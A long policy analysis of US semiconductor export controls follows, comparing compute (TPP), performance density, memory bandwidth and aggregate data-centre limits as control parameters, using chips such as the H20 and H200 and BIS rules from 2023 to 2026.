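Companies do join several dies in one package, so an exempt chip with a TPP near 4,800 is possible, but it would be a strange product. Goujon and Kleinhans estimate that a 12-inch wafer holds 66 dies of the A100's size. If 20 random defects each ruin a different die, 46 good ones remain. A manufacturer could sell 46 A100s or combine the dies in fours to make 11 exempt chips, each slightly slower than one A100. (The same 20 defects would ruin only 3 per cent of the 600 smaller phone chips that fit on a wafer, which is one reason large dies are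 expensive.)

A designer could pad the package more cheaply with older silicon. A die from the 16-nanometre generation costs far less per square millimetre than one from the newest generation, and its full area counts if it has non-planar transistors. The padding would still take up space in the package, and the TPP would still have to stay below 4,800.

### Why limit compute at all?

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would finish in about six months. The same number of chips with a TPP just under 2,400 would take about 3.3 years at the same percentage of peak. To finish in six months, the developer would need about 6,600 of them, along with the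 servers and networking to connect them.

Software can compensate for slow links between chips much better than for low compute throughput. If the arithmetic units are already busy, a cut in total processing performance (TPP) lengthens training however engineers schedule the work. They can still train a smaller model or find an algorithm that needs fewer operations, but developers with unrestricted chips can use the better algorithm too.

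Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of innovation under export controls. They report that it trained on a few thousand H800s and offset their slower links by improving how the chips shared work. Nvidia had not cut the H800's AI computing speed, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence against limiting links than against limiting compute.

Supporters of a compute limit also argue that compute is the scarce input. Algorithms and data can cross a border as files, but chips have to be made in a factory, and few factories can make the best ones. China has capable chip designers. Biren's BR100 has a TPP of 16,384, slightly more than the H100's. But Goujon and Kleinhans note that companies like Biren depend on foreign manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, and US rules also restrict what those manufacturers may make for them. China's own factories produce far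 less. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

Regulators can also add up TPP across chips. The formula sums the processing units on a chip, and the same sum works for a server or a data centre. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Dividing by 16 gives the peak number of 16-bit operations per second, in trillions, and multiplying by the length of a training run gives the most operations the site could perform. Memory bandwidth can be added up too, but total TPP converts directly into the size of a training run, because developers measure runs in operations. Total link speed is much less useful, because it doesn't show how fast data can travel between two chips at opposite ends of the building.

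The chips' aggregate total processing performance (TPP) is an upper bound on what they can do together, since chips lose time waiting for one another. BIS still found it practical enough to use in November 2026, when it set a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, for data centres serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit counts linked sites together.

### What density adds

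Because TPP adds up across chips, a buyer can get around a per-chip threshold by ordering more chips that each stay below it. BIS added performance density to the controls to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together match a restricted one.

If a designer divided the H100 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, on about 204 square millimetres of silicon. But each chip's performance density would still be 19.45, because area shrinks in proportion to compute, so all four would fall in the upper tier. A designer can lower a chip's density only by getting less compute out of each square millimetre, which gives up the advantage of modern manufacturing.

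BIS had good reason to worry about small chips. In the earlier example, eight H100s shared each layer of a model and spent 0.63 times as long exchanging data as calculating on the forward pass. If 32 quarter-size chips did the same work, each with links as fast as an H100's, that ratio would rise only to 0.69. The smaller chips would need more switches and cables but would lose little speed. Since the 2023 test no longer included link speed, the limit on performance density was the main obstacle to such a design.

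The density limits don't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If a designer divided the H100 into ten chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside both tiers. The buyer would then need ten packages, each with its own memory and links, to replace one H100. That is expensive and awkward, though perhaps not prohibitive for a customer who can't buy the H100. Lowering the 1,600 threshold would make the workaround harder, but it would also require licences for more of the small, efficient chips that do modest AI work in ordinary servers.

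Goujon and Kleinhans think BIS was also trying to discourage designers from making chips for China. They read the 2023 rule as a warning to any such company that "the rules will catch up". A company selling a lower-tier chip had to consider that BIS might move the thresholds in response. They wrote in November 2023 that AMD had been debating versions of its MI250 and MI300 for China and that the new rule had "short-circuited" those plans. Nvidia designed the H20 despite the warning.

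The tiers reduced the compute available on a single exportable chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the fastest Nvidia chip available in the United States by 2025 had 3.54 times the TPP of the fastest one the company could export under the 2022 test, and 23.6 times the TPP of the fastest one it could export under the tiers.

### Memory, the missing part

That comparison uses the same unit as the rule, so it shows how well the tiers limited TPP, not how well they limited everything a buyer might do with a chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves object that the tiers leave out memory size and bandwidth, which matter a great deal for AI. A designer can replace slow memory with HBM without changing TPP or performance density.

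Consider a chip with a TPP just under 2,400, or 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and give it the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. By the roofline formula, memory limits this chip's speed until a task performs about 45 operations per byte. In decode, that corresponds to about 45 users served together. Up to that point, the exempt chip writes answers as fast as the H100, with 15 per cent of its compute. (As before, the sum leaves out the stored conversations, which would let the slower chip keep up with even more users.)

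The density limits may have made such a chip more attractive. They favour a large die with few active arithmetic units, and a large die has a long edge for connecting HBM stacks.

BIS wrote the 2023 rule with training in mind. It explained the new parameters under a heading about ensuring "ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled." It justified the wider coverage by pointing to chips that fell below the 2022 thresholds but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. When it sought public comment on refining the parameters, it asked which chips would raise no concern about training large systems. Since compute usually limits training, TPP was a sensible choice for that purpose.

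A low TPP also restricts some inference. In prefill, the exempt chip would process a long prompt at less than a sixth of the H100's speed. It would also be slower than the H100 in decode once a provider served enough users together, which providers do to keep costs down.

But BIS's own document weakens the reply. In it, BIS warned that China wanted advanced chips for "development and deployment" of AI models. A military that uses a model to plan operations has to run it, and a chip that is poor at training may run it well. BIS later stated the wider aim more plainly in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which presents the limit on data centres as a way to restrict computing power for both training and running advanced models.

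In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the limits it used to decide which licence applications qualified for case-by-case review. It kept total processing performance (TPP), added memory bandwidth, and left out performance density. Leaving out density made sense for this decision because BIS was now willing to consider allowing China to buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, so it had less reason to worry that buyers would combine less powerful chips to get the same compute.

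## The case for controlling memory bandwidth

Soon after the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for China with compute just below the new limits and faster memory than the H100's. The H20 is the main reason US officials and legislators began to treat memory bandwidth as a control parameter.

### How the H20 stayed outside the tiers

The H20 performs at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its die has the same area as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.91. It meets none of the criteria that the Bureau of Industry and Security had set for the two tiers.

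| Tier and test | TPP needed | Density needed | Why the H20 is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, first test | 4,800 or more | Any | TPP far too low |
| Upper, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| Lower, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | TPP too low by 32 |
| Lower, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density too low by 0.29 |

Nvidia didn't have to cut the H20's memory. The H100 has five working stacks of HBM, each delivering about 670 GB/s, for a total of 3,350 GB/s. The H20 has six, for a total of 4,000 GB/s. It has 15 per cent of the H100's compute but 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

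*The H20 Problem*, published by the think tank Institute for Progress in April 2025, says the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly the same percentage, so the figure fits decode with few users but not inference in general, because the H20 is much slower in prefill.

Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H20 chip in large numbers. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* repeats an estimate that the chip earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. Orders pending in early 2025 were worth another $16 billion and, according to the Institute for Progress, would have more than doubled the number of H20s in China.

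### Why inference matters for building models

BIS wrote the 2023 tiers mainly with training in mind. The Institute for Progress argues that this focus is out of date because developers now use inference to build models as well. They have existing models write synthetic data to train new ones. They also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is decode, which a chip that is slow at adjusting weights can still do while faster chips do the rest.

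Inference also affects how capable a trained model is. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and writing more steps tends to improve the answers.

Long answers also make decode depend more on memory. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. Its stored record of a conversation grows by about 0.33 MB per token, to about 10 GB for an answer of 30,000 tokens. With 16 such answers in progress, each step requires reading 140 GB of weights and 157 GB of records.

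The chips perform about eight operations per byte of these records, however many users they serve. Keeping the arithmetic units busy takes about 37 operations per byte on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of both chips in this part of the work.

This supports controlling memory bandwidth, but compute still matters. A developer who generates thousands of short attempts at once can keep the arithmetic units busy, and updating the weights afterwards takes a lot of compute.

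### Controlling memory before it reaches a chip

BIS first used memory bandwidth as a parameter for the memory itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced a licence requirement for HBM, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs locates in a new paragraph of the existing entry, 3A090.c. The requirement applies above a memory bandwidth density of 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

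memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the memory stack or package

An HBM stack in the H20 delivers about 670 GB/s from a footprint of roughly 110 square millimetres, a bandwidth density of about 6 GB/s per square millimetre. A current graphics memory chip (GDDR7) delivers about 112 GB/s from a package of 168 square millimetres, a density of about 0.7. The threshold lies well between the two, so BIS could control HBM without affecting the memory in gaming cards.

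The supply of HBM also makes it a convenient target. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that three companies, two South Korean and one American, make 97 per cent of it, and that it accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. Manufacturers make HBM separately and join it to the processor late in production, so a government can withhold it from a company that already has processors, as Huawei did.

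Chinese companies had plenty of warning, though. According to AI Frontiers, they stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before the control took effect, including 7 million in the final month. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C processors.

The 2024 control covers HBM stacks sold on their own but not those already built into an AI chip, so a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy six stacks could still buy an H20 with six inside. According to AI Frontiers, Taiwanese companies reportedly used the same gap more crudely, attaching Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors so that the buyer could remove the stacks in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes this trade has since stopped.

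The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to close the gap:

- Require a licence for any data-centre chip that contains HBM of the kind BIS already controls.
- Add a threshold for the chip's total memory bandwidth to the existing limits on TPP and performance density.

A test for whether a chip has HBM would reuse existing definitions, but it would treat a chip with one stack like a chip with eight. It would also miss chips that get their bandwidth from other memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, reaches 1,792 GB/s with 16 GDDR7 chips instead of HBM. The Institute for Progress considers a bandwidth threshold more flexible because it applies to any kind of memory and BIS can raise or lower it, and US officials also chose a bandwidth threshold.

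### The April 2025 letters

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the chip needed a licence for export to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The Commerce Department said the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

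Nvidia's own filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission is more specific. It describes a licence requirement for the H20 and for any other chip that matches its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The filing gives no figures. Those came out through Intel, which, according to TrendForce, reportedly told customers that a chip needed a licence for China if it reached any of three limits:

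- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, which includes the links to other chips
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The next table applies these limits to several Nvidia chips. The link figures include the PCIe connection plus NVLink on chips that have it.

| Chip | Memory, GB/s | Links, GB/s | Sum, GB/s | Limits reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 | None |
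| V100 | 900 | 332 | 1,232 | None |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 | Memory and sum |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,039 | 664 | 2,703 | Memory and sum |
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Memory and sum |

The H20 has nearly three times the permitted memory bandwidth, but its interconnect bandwidth is slightly below the limit. The letters therefore did less to bring back interconnect bandwidth as a control parameter than Nvidia's wording suggests. An interconnect limit of 1,100 GB/s would matter mainly for a chip with faster links than the H20's and little or no external memory.

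The combined limit has more effect than the two separate limits, which on their own would allow a chip with a total of almost 2,500 GB/s. Under the combined limit, a chip with memory bandwidth just under 1,400 GB/s can have only about 300 GB/s of link bandwidth, half the A100's NVLink speed. A chip that keeps the H20's links can have only about 670 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the output of a single HBM stack. Nvidia has since designed chips for China with memory bandwidth just under 1,400 GB/s.

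The government said it sent the letters because buyers might use the chips in supercomputers, and Nellis and Freifeld note that fast memory and links could make the H20 useful for that. The Institute for Progress had already raised this risk, estimating that buyers would have had to spread 1.3 million H20s over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 chips in each, to keep every cluster below the size that US rules treat as a supercomputer. But memory bandwidth has more to do with inference than with cluster size, so the limits fit the institute's argument about inference better than they fit the government's stated reason.

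The letters imposed controls quickly, but they were expensive for the companies that received them. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and AMD expected to lose $800 million. Other sellers had to guess at the limits, because the threshold was not on the control list and the word "equivalents" is hard to apply to a data sheet.

The US government soon became willing to negotiate over the licence requirement. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and MI308 in China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and its sales never recovered.

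### The January 2026 licensing limits

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a faster chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, BIS reviews licence applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the standard kind of working memory and includes HBM and graphics memory.)

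| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |

BIS evidently set the TPP limit just above AMD's MI325X. A tariff that the White House announced the same week fits the H200 and the MI325X even more closely. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the tariff's two bands. One covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, which fits the H200. The other covers chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s, which fits the MI325X. The tariff uses these parameters to identify particular products, which doesn't require a theory of how bandwidth relates to risk.

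The memory limit does, however, exclude some chips that the TPP limit alone would allow. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. If BIS had limited only TPP, Nvidia could have cut the B200's TPP below 21,000, left its memory unchanged and applied for a licence. That chip would have been a much more powerful version of the H20. It would also have failed a separate condition, that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

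Chips that meet the January figures still need a licence, but their applications get individual review instead of a presumption of denial, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The seller must show that the sale won't delay American orders, that exports to China stay within half of the product's US sales, and that the buyer will keep out military users, including remote ones. Resales to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. A seller therefore needs a licence at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, under the limits Intel reported, and can expect a refusal at 6,500 GB/s.

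BIS defines memory bandwidth as the total rate of data transfer between the chip and all its DRAM, whether inside or outside the package. If the chip reaches some of its memory over a link to another device, that traffic must count towards either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't avoid counting it by moving the memory. Applicants must report memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, TPP, memory capacity and peak power, but only TPP and memory bandwidth have limits. An independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's performance before shipment.

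The limits still appear to be in force. Morrison Foerster does not list them among the changes in the November 2026 rule on data centres, which does not cover loose HBM. But how much the limits constrain sales depends on how officials review applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

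### What Congress would set

Members of Congress have proposed putting chip thresholds into law, where BIS could not change them as easily. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Its text (Congressional Record, 2025) includes a policy of denying licences for the most powerful chips, using a TPP of 4,800 as the threshold. That passage does not mention memory. The Senate passed the Act as part of a defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. Senator Jim Banks sponsored the Act, and his office says its core principles went into the January rule (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which does require exporters to put American orders first.

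The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further on memory. The House version of December 2025, as Mayer Brown describe it, relied on the existing control list entries and would have given Congress 30 days' notice before BIS issued a licence. The Senate bill, which AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) dates to 30 April 2026, contains its own thresholds. In the US Senate text, a chip would need a licence if it met any of these conditions:

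- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The compute and density conditions repeat the lower boundaries of the 2023 tiers. Only the bandwidth condition would cover the H20. The bandwidth figures match those in Intel's reported message to customers and in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026.

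Putting the figures into law would give every seller a published threshold, which the letters did not provide. But the Commerce Department could not change the figures until 24 months after it delivered a national AI strategy to Congress. If memory bandwidth keeps doubling about every 3.4 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre chips, it will grow by about half in two years, and a larger number of ordinary products will reach 1,400 GB/s.

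A 2026 draft bill in the US House of Representatives would have the government track China's AI hardware by processing power, interconnect bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth". The last term could mean either memory capacity or memory bandwidth.

### The cost to ordinary users

A limit on memory bandwidth affects commercial services directly. Nellis and Freifeld report that Chinese internet companies were ordering more H20s in early 2025 because of demand for DeepSeek's cheap models, and that inference was fast becoming the largest part of the AI chip market. Most inference is answering users' questions. When memory bandwidth limits speed, a provider needs almost three times as many chips at 1,400 GB/s as H20s to do the same work.

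Supporters can reply that the same chip can answer customers during the day and generate training data at night. If the aim is also to limit how widely Chinese companies and the military can use advanced models, as BIS's later documents state, then slower inference is part of the purpose. People who object to that disagree with the policy's aim, so a different parameter would not satisfy them.

Where to set the threshold is a separate matter. The 1,400 GB/s limit already covers the memory of a top gaming card. A higher limit would exempt more ordinary products and would still have covered the H20.

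### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips may buy from Huawei instead, giving it the revenue and customers to improve its own chips. This worry contributed to the January 2026 rule. Kessler, announcing the rule for the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and AI Frontiers attributes the decision partly to a wish to counter Huawei.

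The main reply is that Huawei's chips are not good enough or numerous enough to replace Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress reported in 2025 that the 910C would have about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei might have parts for only about a million 910Cs. Under US regulations, a foreign product makes a control ineffective only if it is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities, and the think tank argued that the 910C would not meet the quantity requirement. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, adds that Huawei's chips have weaker interconnects and immature software. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so the Institute for Progress also argues that each H20 made for China uses factory capacity that could produce a chip for an American buyer.

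Memory is an especially weak point for Huawei. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese factories could make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 H100-class chips, though it calls the figure highly uncertain. It also notes that each H200 includes HBM, so every one sold to China supplies memory bandwidth that the 2024 control was meant to withhold.

AI Frontiers recommends basing controls on the best chips China can make in large quantities rather than the best American ones. That principle is hard to apply to memory bandwidth. Huawei's 910C, when built with stockpiled Korean memory, has about the same memory bandwidth as the H100, so a limit of 1,400 GB/s blocks exports of chips with much slower memory than Huawei's best. The limit makes more sense if Huawei cannot produce enough 910Cs, and estimates of how many it can make from stockpiled parts alone range from one million to 1.6 million.

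Events in 2026 have weakened the argument that selling American chips to China would keep buyers there away from Huawei. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Chinese companies still wanted more computing power, and several large ones had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but their government was pressing them to buy Chinese chips even when American ones were on offer.

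## The case against relying on any per-chip parameter

The arguments for link speed, compute and memory bandwidth all assume that BIS can achieve its aims by controlling some property of the chip. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reply that better software will make up for any performance lost to a threshold. Chip makers complain that fixed thresholds soon cover ordinary products and push buyers to foreign suppliers. Others want BIS to count a buyer's total computing power, and in November 2026 BIS partly did so.

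### Better software on weaker chips

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) call hardware-based export controls futile in *Whack-a-Chip*. Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 with its weights and training code. It matched or outperformed other open models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several standard tests. Tencent wrote in the code's README file that it had trained the model on H20s, which could then be exported without a licence.

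The researchers trained nothing themselves. They read Tencent's code and picked out the methods that get more from limited hardware:

- Mixture of experts: the model uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 52 billion of them.
- Mixed precision: the chips do much of the work in 16-bit numbers, which can make training on an A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as with 32-bit numbers.
- Sharding: a software library called DeepSpeed spreads the weights and their corrections over many chips, so that no chip has to hold everything.
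- Direct transfer: chips send data to each other without going through the server's main processor.

All of these techniques also work on an H100, so they don't close the gap between the two chips. Mixed precision doesn't avoid the compute threshold either, because total processing performance (TPP) already includes a chip's 16-bit speed.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to identify the chips Tencent had used from its code. The code relies on a communications library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a 16-bit format that Nvidia has supported since 2020, and a kind of direct transfer that Nvidia allows only on data-centre products. A few chips fit, including the A100, the H100 and the H20, and the researchers could not tell from the code which of them Tencent had used. The claim about the H20 therefore depends on Tencent's own statement. Tencent had said publicly that it used A100s for an earlier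 image model, so it had access to controlled chips.

*Whack-a-Chip* gives no number of chips, training time or cost for Hunyuan-Large, and without them nobody can tell how much the compute threshold hindered Tencent. If the model was trained on 7 trillion tokens, at six operations per active weight for each token, the run would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of peak performance, either 10,000 H20s or 1,500 H100s would finish it in about six weeks. Both clusters would produce the same model, so its test scores can't show whether training it took the extra 8,500 chips.

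A frontier training run is much larger than Tencent's. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 195,000 H20s or 29,000 H100s. Tencent's model is good evidence that H20s can train a strong open model, but not that a developer could afford to train a frontier model on them.

The H20 is also a poor test of whether chips below any threshold would be adequate. Nvidia had reduced its compute but left it with fast links and 96 GB of memory, more than the usual H100's 80 GB. Gupta and colleagues themselves think large memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. Their estimate that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance is generous for training, since its TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's. A chip that also had slow memory and slow links would have been a harder test.

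The argument about incentives is stronger. China's market for gaming hardware was worth about $33 billion in 2023, so GPU makers have good reason to keep designing products just under export-control thresholds. The RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,285, exceeded the 2023 threshold, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for China. Some restrictions are also easy to undo. Nvidia's drivers block direct transfers between RTX 4090s, but in June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that allow them.

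Gupta and colleagues propose that the government decide which uses of AI threaten public safety, build benchmarks for those uses, and train models on restricted hardware to estimate what Chinese developers could achieve. This would provide the comparison missing from their study.

### Ordinary products and foreign suppliers

In its comments on the October 2023 tiers, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) argues that revenue from foreign sales pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Its members, who earn more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue, make more than 80 per cent of their sales abroad. China accounted for 35 per cent of US chip sales in 2022.

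Its most interesting argument is that lowering a threshold to catch a chip redesigned to comply with it can help Chinese chip makers more than that chip helped their customers. If the United States withholds only the very best chips, a Chinese rival must spend heavily to reach a small market. Extending the controls to slower chips gives the rival a much bigger market without American competitors, so the investment starts to become profitable.

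The Semiconductor Industry Association adds that some foreign companies avoid American parts even when no rule affects them, because they fear future controls. It cites a finding that Chinese firms won 47 per cent of Chinese chip factories' equipment tenders in the first eight months of 2023 as evidence that Chinese suppliers are gaining. But that figure covers manufacturing tools, which come under separate rules, and China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Beijing's later restrictions on H200 imports suggest that it would have favoured Chinese suppliers even without US controls.

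The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. The association said the rule would cover older chips used in gaming, education and agriculture. Nvidia complained publicly that it covered technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs".

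One exception allowed each buyer in most countries up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 750 of the newer B200s. The Semiconductor Industry Association called this limit "already outdated" because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled within two years. Since this limit applied to total compute, replacing per-chip limits with limits on the total may not keep export controls from becoming outdated.

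The association's practical requests would apply to any parameter. It wants BIS to remove controls from products as technology advances, to license competing products faster once it has approved one of them, and to publish a register of approvals. The association says that without a register, companies learn what BIS will license through rumours and market research.

### Counting total compute

A per-chip threshold applies in the same way to an order for one chip and an order for 100,000. A university department needs a licence to buy a single H200, but before April 2025 a company could buy hundreds of thousands of H20s without one, unless they were going into a supercomputer. Together, 10,000 H20s can do the training work of 1,500 H100s. If the aim is to limit what a developer can train, the total computing power of its chips matters more than the speed of each one.

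The AI Diffusion Rule, an early attempt to act on this, gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that India and Luxembourg would get the same amount, and that one large cloud company could use up a whole country's share. It also warned that the same silicon could count several times as it crossed borders during manufacture.

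The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The January 2026 rule sets a looser cap, half of a product's US sales, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also measures in aggregate TPP. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this cap would allow up to 850,000 H200s.

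These limits apply to chips that go to China. A Chinese company could also rent chips outside China, and for years BIS did not treat this as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

### The November 2026 limit

The November rule narrows that exemption. A seller now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement just by not asking.

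An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Running at 40 per cent of peak, they could train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in about eight months, but would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is therefore high enough for a lot of commercial work and for training medium-sized models, but too low for frontier training.

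Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds sites together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. These would be of little use for one large training run, which would need constant communication between sites, but they would suit inference, because each site can answer its own users.

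The rule also depends on how the chips are used. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts or online shop products, because it does not consider them the same threat. Above the limit, it reviews licence applications case by case.

Throughout the rule, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where its January rule used "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In a footnote, BIS attributes the change to an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term does not affect the calculation.

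### The total still needs a per-chip measure

BIS can't calculate a data centre's total without scoring each chip, and the choice of score affects which chips a buyer would prefer. The table shows how many chips of each type add up to 12,000,000 TPP.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Number of chips | Their total memory bandwidth, million GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 | 20.3 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.6 |
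| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 2.7 |

For the same total TPP, H20s have more than five times the memory bandwidth of H200s, so a data centre full of H20s would be much better at decode. A limit on total TPP doesn't account for this difference, and neither does a limit on each chip's TPP.

The list of covered chips also depends on a per-chip test. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre control applies to chips in entry 3A090 and to computers containing them. The H20 falls outside that entry's thresholds, so a foreign data centre could apparently buy 10,000 of them for Chinese customers without a licence under this provision, even though their combined TPP would be nearly twice the limit. The House Select Committee on the CCP likewise combined its 10 per cent cap with four per-chip measures: TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

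BIS could have totalled one of the bandwidth measures instead of TPP, but that total would be a less useful guide to the size of a training run. A training run takes a fixed number of operations, so total TPP limits its size. The number of bytes that chips must read from memory depends on how the operator organises the work.

Suppose 32 people are using a model with 70 billion weights, stored in 70 GB at 8 bits each. One H200 takes about 15 milliseconds to read the weights and write one token for each user. If a second H200 with its own copy takes over half the users, the total memory bandwidth doubles, but each chip still needs 15 milliseconds to read its copy. Together they still write 32 tokens in that time, and they read twice as many bytes to perform the same 4.5 trillion operations. This ignores the stored conversations, which the two chips would divide between them. The provider could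 use the extra bandwidth to serve more users, so total bandwidth alone is not enough to calculate a limit on how many tokens the site can write.

Adding up interconnect bandwidth is even less informative. The 758 H200s have links totalling about 680,000 GB/s whether they form one cluster or sit in 95 unconnected servers. The sum also counts each transfer twice, once at the sending chip and once at the receiving chip.

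### What a seller can know

Defenders of per-chip thresholds reply that a seller can find a chip's TPP or memory bandwidth before the sale, and that value stays the same whoever owns the chip later. A limit on total compute or on use depends on facts that change after delivery. A data centre might open with European customers and sign a Chinese one a year later, or a tenant that rented chips for a recommender system might start training a language model on them.

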